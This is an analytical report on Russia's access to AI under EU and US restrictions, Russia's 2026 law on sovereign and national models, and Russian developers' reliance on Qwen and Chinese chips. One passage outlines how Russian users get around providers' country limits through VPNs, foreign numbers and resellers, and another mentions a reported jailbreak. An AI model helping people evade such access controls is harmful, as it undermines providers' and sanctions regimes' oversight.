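In April 2026 the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* added "managed security services" to its list of banned services. The ban took effect on 25 May. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU's 20th Russia Sanctions Package*, it covers help after a cyberattack, security audits, expert advice and penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. The EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* describes it more loosely as a ban on cybersecurity services to Russia.

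A Russian bank can keep a downloaded model on its own servers, but it can't hire a European firm to look for weaknesses in the system or help after a break-in. This makes it somewhat harder to run any AI system safely. Russia has a large cybersecurity industry, including Kaspersky, so the loss is smaller than it would be for a country without one.

The EU has been more careful about restricting internet access. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), a text dated 23 July for a further sanctions package, would make it easier to supply what the general public in Russia needs to stay online, but would leave the AI and computing bans unchanged.

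### American companies and Russian users

OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in Russia, and Google and Anthropic also leave Russia off their lists of supported countries. In September 2025, Anthropic added a rule refusing service to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it does not serve. The announcement was mainly about China, but the rule also applies to Russian-owned firms.

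Anthropic's rule is stricter than EU law in one respect. A European company may sell AI services to a Russian bank's subsidiary in Kazakhstan, as long as the services are not really for the parent bank in Moscow. Anthropic would refuse to serve the subsidiary however it planned to use the model.

Individuals can easily get around limits based on location. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a computer in Russia appear to be elsewhere, and a foreign phone number helps with registration. Because Russian-issued Visa and Mastercard cards stopped working abroad in 2022, a subscriber also needs a foreign card or someone else to pay. Users can also go through a reseller, who holds an account in a permitted country and relays questions and answers for a fee.

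Some Russian users certainly get around OpenAI's access restrictions. In May 2024, the company reported that it had closed accounts behind two covert propaganda operations from Russia. This is evidence that people with a strong motive could reach its models, but it does not show how many ordinary Russians do.

Workarounds like these are a poor choice for important work because the AI company can close the account without warning and the reseller may be able to read everything that passes through. A student might accept those risks for help with an essay, but a hospital could hardly send patient records that way.

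### How allies lost two American models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting foreign nationals use Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). The order still allowed Americans to use them, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

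The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains why a rule that formally applied to foreigners amounted to a general shutdown. Anthropic could hardly sort so many users by nationality at short notice, and some of the employees who built and maintained the models were foreign.

Accounts of what prompted the order differ. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to an Amazon report of a jailbreak, a way of making a model ignore its safety limits. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. It also mentions the view that the order continued a dispute that began when Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its models.

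The legal basis is also in doubt. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Until then it had applied them almost entirely to the chip trade. A Biden administration rule briefly extended the controls to model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

A person who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, never its weights. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this theory fits hosted models poorly. A dangerous answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has said that potential access to such outputs is not a release. The objection is strong,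 but it did not help customers in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order before trying to get it reversed.

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 stayed blocked longer, the Washington think tank CEPA noted. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the models returned the next day.

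The official reason for the controls was that the models could help attackers find severe software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert whom Anthropic asked to assess the research behind the dispute, concluded that the controls on Fable 5 "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA. OpenAI also limited the release of its most advanced model because the White House had similar concerns. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, calls the result de facto licensing.

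The order also undercut the administration's trade policy, which offered selected companies faster export licences, federal credit and diplomatic help to sell American AI abroad. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites an unnamed industry source who said customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." The industry has an interest in making this argument because it wants fewer controls, but the order had just shown that the risk was real.

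Eye on AI's newsletter *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026), published five days after the order, reported "panic" in Europe over AI sovereignty and delight among China's open-source developers. This is a journalist's summary of the mood and doesn't show that any European government changed its policy because of the order.

European governments did have a new reason to worry. The order made no distinction between allies and adversaries, but Germans lost a service that Russians were never supposed to have. The cut-off was short and covered only two models, and customers could switch to older models or to another company's. An order against every hosted American model would be much more serious, and European governments could not count on getting three weeks' notice, or any.

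### Hosted, downloaded and home-trained models

The damage from a cut-off depends mainly on where the weights and the chips are:

| Arrangement | On the day of the cut-off | In the following years |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Stops working | The customer needs another supplier or a model of its own |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own chips | Keeps working | It ages without updates or support, and broken chips are hard to replace |
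| Model trained at home on imported chips | Keeps working | Its developer can still improve it, but new versions take longer as the chips fail or become outdated |

Hosted models are the most exposed to a shutoff, but the harm depends on how the customer uses them. A company that uses a general chatbot to draft letters can move to a competitor in an afternoon, but one that has fine-tuned a model on the supplier's platform usually loses that work as well, because the supplier holds the resulting weights.

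A downloaded model needs surprisingly little hardware. The memory it takes up is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the whole model and users' conversations. One such server could handle a ministry department's use, though a country would need more. Training the model, by contrast, would take a thousand chips three to four months.

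Nobody is obliged to update a downloaded model, so its knowledge stops at the point when its developer finished training it. The user can slow this ageing by connecting the model to current documents or fine-tuning it, but neither will turn it into a next-generation model. A user who finds a serious fault may also have to fix it without the developer's help.

A country that runs an AI model on rented foreign servers can be cut off even if the model has open weights or the country trained it itself, because the owner can shut the servers down. The EU ban explicitly covers hosting a Russian organisation's own model.

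Training at home gives a country the most control over what the model learns and when it changes. It does not remove the dependence on foreign chips, but a chip that is already in a data centre goes on working after the manufacturer leaves. The danger is gradual loss. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and the owner cannot replace them, the number left after t years is:

N = N₀(1 − f)ᵗ

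A cluster that starts with 1,000 chips would have about 774 after five years if 5% failed each year, and about 590 if 10% did. These rates are illustrations, and the real one depends on how heavily the owner uses the machines and how well it maintains them. In either case, the cluster would be slower but still usable. By then, competitors with normal access to the market would have replaced their chips with much faster ones.

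The EU and Russia are vulnerable to different kinds of cut-off. European companies can legally buy Nvidia's chips and run open models on them, so those that rely on hosted American services could prepare a fallback. Russian organisations have already lost official access to those services, so another such cut-off would do them little further harm. They would be harmed more if foreign developers stopped publishing model weights or if the supply of smuggled chips ended.

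## What does Russia's 2026 law on AI models require?

Russia's first federal law on AI requires little of most developers. It creates two statuses, "sovereign" and "national", for large models under Russian control, and offers state support to developers whose models receive either status. It also lets the government decide where organisations may use only such models. The law doesn't ban foreign AI, and much of its effect will depend on rules that the government is still writing.

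President Putin signed the law on 26 July 2026 as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had received the bill on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026), and passed it on 8 July, holding the second and third readings that day. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework law and said deputies would have to return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

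### Which models the law covers, and who sets the rules

The law applies to "large foundation models". To count as one, a model must have at least one billion parameters, be useful for many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software, as the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains. One billion is a low threshold, since a model of that size would fit on a phone.

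The condition about many tasks excludes more systems. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note by another law firm, says the law leaves out specialised systems such as a website's recommendation engine. A senator asked whether models that recognise images or make forecasts, which are common in industry and medicine, would get any support. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, replied that the law focuses first on large foundation models, but that the support measures under discussion are meant for Russian developers in general, as Goncharuk (2026) reported in *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ*.

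The president approves the national AI strategy. Presidential acts and other federal laws can set separate rules for models used in defence, state security, policing, diplomacy and public administration, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026).

The government has the powers that matter most to companies. It chooses the support measures, sets the procedure for awarding each status and decides which uses to reserve for models with a status. The Ministry of Digital Development drafts most of these rules and will keep the register of approved models.

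The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on the two statuses, developers' duties and the labelling of AI-generated content start on 1 March 2027. No Russian model is officially sovereign or national yet. Denuo mentions a transition period for existing systems until 1 September 2032.

### How sovereign and national models differ

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
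|---|---|---|
| Control of the developer | The Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality holds more than 50% of the votes, directly or indirectly | The same |
| Control of the model | The developer creates the model and decides its characteristics at every stage of its life cycle | The developer decides its "essential characteristics", which the government will list |
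| Reproducibility | The developer must be able to repeat the whole development process, including training | Not required |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Data and processing | The model answers requests and stores data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
| Values | The model passes a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

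Reproducibility is the hardest condition to meet for a developer that builds on someone else's model. According to Denuo, the requirement covers the "matrix of initial coefficients", the weights a model has when training begins. A developer that starts from random numbers can generate them again, but one that starts from a Chinese model has only the finished weights and cannot show how they were produced without the original training data and methods.

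The requirements cover the location and ownership of the data centre but not the origin of its chips. A model trained on smuggled Nvidia GPUs could qualify as sovereign, so the status shows who controls a model but not whether its developer could train the next one.

The ownership test leaves room for foreign money, and Denuo expects it to allow joint ventures. Because the test counts votes and accepts indirect control, foreigners could even supply most of the capital. Suppose a Russian state body owns 51% of a holding company, the holding company owns 51% of a developer, and foreign investors own the rest of both. If votes match shares, the foreign part of the developer is:

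0.49 + (0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 0.74

The developer would still pass with about 74% foreign capital, but a separate proposal could make such investment harder. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) describes draft amendments that would add AI to the list of strategic activities, in which foreign investors need state approval. The law firm warns that the wording might cover companies that only use AI in their products.

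### How a model would get its status

The ministry published draft rules for comment in late November 2026. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the procedure. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test whether a model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context". The developer would then apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission would make the final decision, and approved models would go into a public register.

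The security agencies' role could matter as much as the technical criteria, because a model could meet all the criteria and still fail to get the agencies' approval.

It is also unclear what a model must do to pass the values check. The Atlantic Council notes that the law contains no list of forbidden questions and does not dictate answers. It expects developers who want the status to be more cautious than the law requires, for example by refusing some requests or using official terminology, because they cannot be sure what would fail the check. Deputy Minister Alexander Shoitov gave developers reason to be careful in April, when he said AI should have censorship mechanisms that work on both users' questions and models' answers.

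*Sovereign Intelligence*, a strongly critical analysis from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, argues that the law in effect programs models to distort information. The law itself only sets up a test. How much the law distorts models' answers will depend on which questions the institute asks and which answers it accepts, and neither is public so far.

### What developers get in return

The most valuable privilege may be free training data. Developers of sovereign and national models may legally train on copyrighted works if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without a technical barrier such as a paywall. Denuo assumes that developers will not have to pay, since the law does not mention payment.

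A model can receive its status only after training, so a developer whose model fails the check might find that the exemption never covered it. Rights holders have a separate complaint, and Nikolai Zhuravlev, a deputy speaker of the upper house, has asked parliament to revisit the subject.

The draft rules would also give developers access to government datasets and let them request data that the catalogue lacks. Personal data and legally protected secrets would remain unavailable to them. Models with either status would generally have priority for state support, but the law sets no amount of money or computing time.

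In exchange, developers have to secure their models, write operating rules and keep technical documentation. A company that offers a large model without either status only has to tell users who owns the rights to what they make with it.

### Where GigaChat and Alice AI would fit

Sber says it trained GigaChat Ultra Preview from scratch, which makes the model a strong candidate for sovereign status. The Russian state controls Sber, and the bank can run the model in its own data centres. According to Goncharuk, a ministry official, Roman Kuznetsov, has cited GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model.

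It is unclear whether GigaChat would qualify as a sovereign model. According to bne IntelliNews, its developers have acknowledged taking inspiration from DeepSeek V3, and officials say a sovereign model must not contain anything borrowed. Copying published ideas is different from copying code or weights, but the government could still treat it as borrowing. The government also has to decide what proof of reproducibility to accept. Repeating such a large training run would be very expensive, so the ministry will probably accept records instead.

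Yandex's Alice AI could not become a sovereign model in its present form. Yandex says training began from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and Yandex cannot repeat the work that produced those weights. Alice AI could become a national model, because Denuo names Qwen among the open-source models that this category is meant to include. Kuznetsov gave YandexGPT as an example of a national model.

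Yandex would not automatically get even national status. It would have to pass the ownership test, and the law requires a Russian developer to determine the model's essential characteristics, which include its structure. Alibaba chose Qwen's structure, so a strict reading could exclude most Russian models built on foreign weights, which would remove much of the reason for having the category. The November draft seems to avoid this by requiring that the developer control those characteristics and be free to retrain the model and change its functions. A developer can do that with a copy of the weights, a suitable licence and enough chips.

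### Reserving uses for Russian models

The law lets the government specify cases in which organisations may use only sovereign models, only national ones, or either. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of the "sensitive" areas these rules are meant for.

The ministry wants to go much further. Its head, Maksut Shadayev, said on 26 November 2026 that it favoured requiring sovereign and national models in education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure, with some exceptions, according to SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026). Some participants in the government's discussions wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted to let organisations install open models and train them further. The government has not yet decided.

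For example, a hospital that runs Qwen on its own server to summarise patients' records would have to switch to something like GigaChat if the government allowed only sovereign models. If the government also allowed national models, the hospital could buy a registered Russian model built on Qwen, and keep much of the same technology with a Russian company in charge of it. Under the ministry's proposal, a hospital that used a sovereign model could also keep running an open foreign one. Shadayev argues that this would show where foreign models do better and push Russian developers to improve. The transition period might also let the hospital keep its existing system until 2032.

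Such a rule would change more than an outright ban on foreign AI services would, because American suppliers and EU law already stop Russian organisations from officially buying most Western ones. A ban could hurt individuals who reach ChatGPT through a VPN, but the state would struggle to enforce it against them.

Reserved uses affect the open-weight models that Russian organisations run, and an inspector can check what a hospital has installed. Reserved uses also guarantee customers for approved developers. Shadayev acknowledged that free open models are sometimes better than Russian ones, but said Russian developers need demand and income to invest. The government can expand the list of reserved uses without a new law, and any developer who wants those customers has to pass the values check.

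Russia's software register worked similarly and let companies put a Russian name on a largely foreign product. The national category openly allows something similar for AI.

### What happened to the proposed ban

The proposal to ban foreign AI tools came from a separate, broader draft law on the use of AI, which the ministry published on 18 March 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026) reported that the draft could limit or prohibit services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The ministry said it wanted to protect citizens from "covert manipulation" and discriminatory algorithms. The draft would also have introduced "trusted" models, which had to meet state safety and quality standards and process data only in Russia.

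None of this is in the law that Putin signed. Denuo treats the March draft as the law's first version and reports that the drafters dropped the ban on cross-border AI, the trusted models and the liability rules after a presidential council on civil law criticised the text. Firm.One wrote on 17 July that work on the March draft was continuing separately. Both agree that the July law contains no general ban, but if Firm.One is right, the ban could return in another bill. The new law also forbids restrictions on Russians' international cooperation in AI outside certain critical areas, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center.

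Putin's smartphone proposal of 26 November is also milder than a ban. His "choice window" would let phone owners pick an AI model instead of getting a preset one, as Mamrov (2026) reported in *Путин предложил пересмотреть на смартфонах окно выбора вариантов ИИ-моделей*. The list would have to include Russian models, but Putin did not say it should exclude foreign ones. It is only a proposal so far, and it would probably depend on Apple and Google changing their software. If Western developers kept refusing to serve Russia, the list might contain mostly Russian and Chinese models.

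### The government's case

Grigorenko mainly argues that competition in AI is now between countries, and that many foreign developers restrict access to their models. The second claim is clearly true for Russia. The law could give Russian developers customers and data, but it does not give them the chips to replace what they have lost.

He also presents the law as protection against deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. From March 2027, websites and apps with more than 500,000 daily Russian users must let users label AI-generated content. His argument is weak because users don't have to add the labels, and fraudsters won't. Grigorenko has said the government is working on further measures against deepfake fraud.

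When a senator asked how the government would avoid excessive red tape, Grigorenko answered that it would move in small steps, because technology comes first and rules follow. This helps explain why the law leaves so much open. As a result, parliament approved it without knowing which uses the government would reserve or how the government would test a model's values.

### Objections from Rosneft and other businesses

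In April 2026, Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, doubted that anyone could build the models the ministry wanted. Responding to the March draft, it called developing AI in isolation from the rest of the world technically unworkable, according to a Moscow Times report relayed by UNITED24 Media. It argued that Russia had too little computing infrastructure and not enough suitable data in Russian. It wanted developers to be free to use public data from any country, including Wikipedia.

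The final law addresses part of this criticism by letting developers train on freely available works and, in the national category, start from foreign models. The shortage of compute remains. GigaChat Ultra Preview suggests that a Russian company can train a large model by itself, so "unworkable" is too strong. But its developer, Sber, is a very rich bank, and few other companies could do the same. Shadayev expects developers to apply in spring 2027 to register at least two sovereign models and a larger number of national ones.

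The Association of European Businesses objected that phrases such as "strong families" and "the priority of the spiritual over the material" are not legal categories, so officials should not use them to decide which models may enter the market. The final law does not resolve this objection, because it keeps the values check and lets the government set the procedure.

### Kasperskaya's criticism

Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch Group and a prominent lobbyist for Russian IT firms, is the bill's harshest domestic critic. According to bne IntelliNews, she wrote that it gave the government too much power, fundamentally ignored security and would cement the monopoly of Sber and Yandex. She also said it gave citizens almost no protections, such as a right to privacy, a right to refuse the use of AI, or safeguards against automated decisions about their legal status.

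Her criticism about security is partly right. The law requires developers of sovereign and national models to take security measures but does not specify which ones. The November draft adds a requirement for approval by the security agencies, though that may protect the state more than it protects users. InfoWatch sells security software, so it could gain from stricter requirements.

Her argument about citizens' rights is stronger. Russia's existing law on personal data still applies, so people have some protection, but the AI law gives patients no way to refuse a diagnosis made with AI. If the government makes Russian models mandatory in hospitals and schools, many people will find it hard to avoid them.

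Whether Sber and Yandex will become a monopoly depends on which models qualify for the reserved uses. A sovereign-only rule would favour Sber, because the other main Russian models were built on Qwen, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. If national models also qualified, companies such as T-Bank and the mobile operator MTS could compete. Firm.One, which has no evident stake in the dispute, warns that state support, reserved markets and the high cost of training could make these developers dominant under Russian competition law. That law would then forbid them to abuse their position, for example by refusing rivals access to data without justification.

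No official is known to have answered Kasperskaya directly. Shadayev has said that the registration requirements are not excessive and that the ministry wants many registered models and continued competition. His remarks address her point about monopoly but not her point about citizens' rights.

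## Who supplies Russia's AI, and who buys it?

Most of the well-known Russian language models began as copies of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. GigaChat is the main exception, and in September 2026 Yandex released a model it had trained from scratch. Russian developers still depend heavily on American-designed chips, though the country's two biggest banks are turning to Chinese ones. Most buyers of Russian AI are Russian businesses and state bodies. Sber wants to sell its models to foreign governments too, but no signed contract has become public.

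### How developers turn Qwen into a Russian model

T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, gives the most detailed account of the process in *T-pro 2.0* (2025). The bank's team started with the weights of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone may download and modify.

T-Bank then changed the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. Qwen's list has relatively few Russian entries, so the model splits Russian words into many short pieces. T-Bank replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens with Cyrillic ones. On Russian Wikipedia, the share of words that fit into one or two tokens rose from 38% to 60%. Across eight languages written in Cyrillic, the average word shrank from 3.63 tokens to 2.71. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so processing such text took about a quarter less computation.

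A model has to learn what new tokens mean, so the team trained it on another 40 billion tokens, about half Russian and a third English. The data consisted of questions and tasks with answers, and a larger Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, rewrote all the answers.

In the last stage, the team fine-tuned T-pro 2.0 on about 500,000 examples, with answers mostly from Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3. The model then wrote 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions. A scoring model adapted from Qwen3-32B picked the best and worst answers in each set, and further training made answers like the best more likely. T-pro 2.0's original weights, most of its example answers and the base for its scoring model therefore came from Chinese models.

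The rule for training compute shows why this route is attractive. The extra training on 40 billion tokens takes:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ operations

A hundred H100s, about as many chips as MSU-270 reportedly has, could do this training, on about 40 billion tokens, in just over two days. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, 900 times as many, which would take the same hundred chips five and a half years. The estimate leaves out later tuning and generating the answers. According to The Russia Program, T-Bank says that using an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost.

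T-Bank's own tests suggest that its adaptation of Qwen3-32B improved the model's Russian, but that the model's mathematical ability came from the original Qwen weights. On MERA, a collection of Russian-language tests, the adapted model, T-pro 2.0, scored 0.66 and the original scored 0.582. On a Russian translation of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, T-pro 2.0 scored 0.704 and the original scored 0.706.

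*Vikhr* (2024), a paper on an earlier family of Russian models, reports that adapting an English-oriented model to Russian through continued training can weaken its reasoning. In early experiments, some adapted models did worse than the original even on Russian tests.

### How outsiders can identify the original model

A model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses, is often the easiest clue that it was built from another model. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, and most of them remain even after T-Bank's changes. Two companies are unlikely to arrive at the same long list by chance. A matching number and size of layers is weaker evidence, because anyone can copy a published design.

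If both models have open weights, a researcher can compare the numbers themselves. One common measure is:

similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding weights in the two models. Separately trained models start from different random numbers, so their score is usually close to 0. Further training tends to move weights only a little, so a model and its adapted version have a score close to 1.

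*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes another method, which works even if the models' designs differ. It compares the probabilities that models assign to the same set of texts. Related models tend to assign similar probabilities, but many hosted services do not reveal the probabilities the method needs.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests traced every major Russian model except GigaChat to Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews. There is reason for some caution, because testers of a hosted model may have only its answers to go on, and a model trained from scratch on Qwen's output could answer like Qwen without containing any of its weights. The developers' documentation confirms the result for T-pro 2.0 and Alice AI. The tests are the main evidence for Cotype, from the mobile operator MTS, and BerryLM, from the online retailer Wildberries. They linked Cotype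 to Qwen-2.5-32B.

### Yandex's move away from Qwen

Res Publica's *Censored AI*, a strongly anti-Kremlin article, reports that in July 2026 German Gref, the head of Yandex's main competitor, Sber, publicly accused Yandex of making YandexGPT-5 by fine-tuning Qwen, and that Yandex denied it. But according to Yandex's documentation, as quoted by bne IntelliNews, the company started one model from Qwen-2.5-32B and Alice AI from Qwen3-235B. Using Qwen3-235B cut Alice AI's training time by roughly a factor of ten.

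Yandex did more to build Alice AI than "fine-tuning" suggests. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's own technical report (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026), says the company continued Qwen's training on several trillion tokens, dozens of times as many as T-Bank used.

The same report describes the new model, which Yandex trained from random numbers on about 18 trillion tokens. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which keeps the training cheap:

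6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

A thousand H100s would need about nine days at the speed assumed earlier, though models of this type often run less efficiently. Adapting Qwen3-235B took more computation than this if "several trillion" means at least three trillion, because that model uses 22 billion parameters for each token. Yandex therefore probably had enough chips to train a small model from scratch in 2025, but starting from Qwen gave it a much larger one for similar effort.

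Yandex's new model scored 67.9% on a test of Russian factual knowledge, compared with 65.9% for its Qwen-based predecessor and 65.4% for a larger DeepSeek model. On English trivia, it scored 79.0%, while the DeepSeek model scored 89.4%. Yandex ran these tests and wrote the Russian one. The company describes the model as a step toward a new reasoning model for its Alice AI assistant.

A Yandex spokesperson said the company had used no foreign third-party components in Alice AI Foundation LLM, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). The claim holds for the model's weights, but much of the design is foreign. The model uses two techniques from the Chinese company Moonshot and a third from DeepSeek-V3. Yandex also used its older, Qwen-based model to help choose legal documents for the training data.

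### What GigaChat took from DeepSeek

Reports conflict on whether Sber built its GigaChat models from scratch or adapted Chinese ones. The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that GigaChat MAX was based on DeepSeek's code, and The Russia Program lists Sber among companies whose models are reportedly adapted from Chinese ones. In *GigaChat Family* (2025), Sber says it created its models from scratch. Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025), which reads like a press release, says the same of GigaChat 3.

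Both accounts can be partly right, because a model's code does not contain its weights. A developer can take DeepSeek's published design, start with random weights and train the model on other data.

Sber says it did this for GigaChat 3, and the details are consistent with that claim. According to *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber's technical description of a later version, the model divides its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few at a time. It also compresses its record of earlier text and predicts several tokens at once. DeepSeek-V3 does all three, and Sber refers users to DeepSeek's instructions for running the model. But GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has 702 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, so Sber could not simply have copied DeepSeek's weights.

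The next version moved further from DeepSeek. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes a model with 432 billion parameters and a different mix of layers. Sber published the weights along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Anyone can compare these with DeepSeek's weights, so Sber would have risked exposure by copying them. The evidence strongly suggests that GigaChat 3 and its successors borrowed DeepSeek's design but not its weights.

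Sber trained GigaChat partly on about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other models wrote or helped to write. Its description of GigaChat 3.1 does not name those models. If some were Chinese, GigaChat may have learned from them indirectly.

In Sber's own tests, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 61.0. The gap was much wider on a test of command-line tasks, where GigaChat scored 13.5 and DeepSeek scored 29.2. DeepSeek has since released V4.

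### What Russian businesses use

Yandex AI Studio, a cloud platform for businesses, offers Yandex's models alongside foreign open ones. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, citing the business daily Kommersant, gives each model's share of the tokens processed in the first half of 2026:

| Model | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Yandex's own models | 54% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 21.2% |
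| DeepSeek | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 7.5% |

The remaining 3.8% went to other models. Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese, together account for 34.7%, but the full Chinese share is larger because some of Yandex's own models started from Qwen. If all of them had, the share would be 88.7%. The true figure is between the two, since Yandex trained at least one of its smaller models from scratch.

Use of Chinese models on Yandex's platform grew more than fivefold in a year. On MTS's MWS Cloud, use in the first half of 2026 was 11 times the total for all of 2025. Neither company gave the starting amount. Companies told Kommersant that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones, cost less and were easier to pay for from Russia.

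In January 2025, The Moscow Times reported that Qwen was nearly unusable in Russian, citing Sber's technical blog. Sber had a competing product to promote, and newer versions of Qwen have since made the assessment outdated.

OpenAI has 7.5% even though it does not serve Russia. It published the weights of GPT-OSS, so a Russian cloud company can run the model without an OpenAI account.

### The search for Chinese chips

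During Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Gref said he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, but did not say which ones. Bryanski (2026), in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*, reported that Sber faces stiff competition. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950, the most advanced Chinese AI chip, which does not yet match Nvidia's H200. Chinese suppliers put domestic customers first and leave Russian companies waiting for years, according to bne IntelliNews.

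VTB, another state-controlled bank, has got further. T-invariant reported that VTB installed its first Chinese graphics processors in March 2026 and that Vadim Kulik, a senior executive, said they worked reliably with the bank's existing systems. VTB calls this a pilot and has not said how many processors it bought.

VTB plans to use the processors for tasks such as speech recognition and text analysis. An engineer told T-invariant that running existing models on Chinese chips is quite feasible, but creating new ones is much harder. Developers have spent years writing training programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and would have to adapt them for the Chinese chips. Sber's deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, also described CUDA as a barrier to newcomers, according to Kohanets in *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at “Traditional Values”*. Yandex's report on its new model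 also mentions CUDA, which suggests that Yandex trained the model on Nvidia chips.

### Has Russia exchanged American for Chinese dependence?

The Russia Program argues that Russia is becoming less dependent on the United States and more dependent on China. This is largely true of open-weight models. In 2024, Russian researchers were still adapting Western models. For example, *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (2024) adapted Meta's Llama 3 and a model from the French company Mistral. In 2026, researchers usually started with China's Qwen models.

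Russia now depends on Chinese AI models as well as American technology, although Sber and Yandex have shown that they can train models of their own. Smuggled Nvidia chips and CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, are still central to Russian AI. Kohanets reports that the first officially registered AI assistant for Russian government employees ran on open-source programs by American developers.

The kind of dependence matters as much as the country, because suppliers can withhold some things and not others:

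| What Russia uses | Main source | What the supplier can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already downloaded | China | Nothing |
| Future open-weight models | China | The next release, or permission to use it commercially |
| Chips | The United States, through intermediaries, and increasingly China | New chips, spare parts and repairs |
| Software for the chips | The chipmakers | Updates and technical support |

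Alibaba cannot stop T-Bank from using Qwen3-32B, but it does not have to publish a successor. It already withholds the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest model in that family. Decisions unrelated to Russia could also interrupt the supply. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) discusses the possible break-up of the Qwen team. Russian developers could probably cope with losing Qwen, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also publish weights, but they would have more trouble if Beijing told all Chinese companies to stop publishing them.

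Beijing therefore has less power over Russian AI than Microsoft or SAP had over Russian offices in 2022. It could slow future progress but not switch off the models already in use. Its influence would grow if Russian data centres came to rely on Chinese chips, which wear out and need replacing.

### Should Washington offer Russia open models?

The Russia Program thinks cutting Russia off completely is a mistake. It wants the United States to keep blocking chips for military use but release open-weight models that Russian developers can use in civilian products. It argues that developers who build on American tools also adopt American technical standards, and this is one of the few channels of influence left. To make the offer believable, Washington would have to promise not to withdraw it suddenly.

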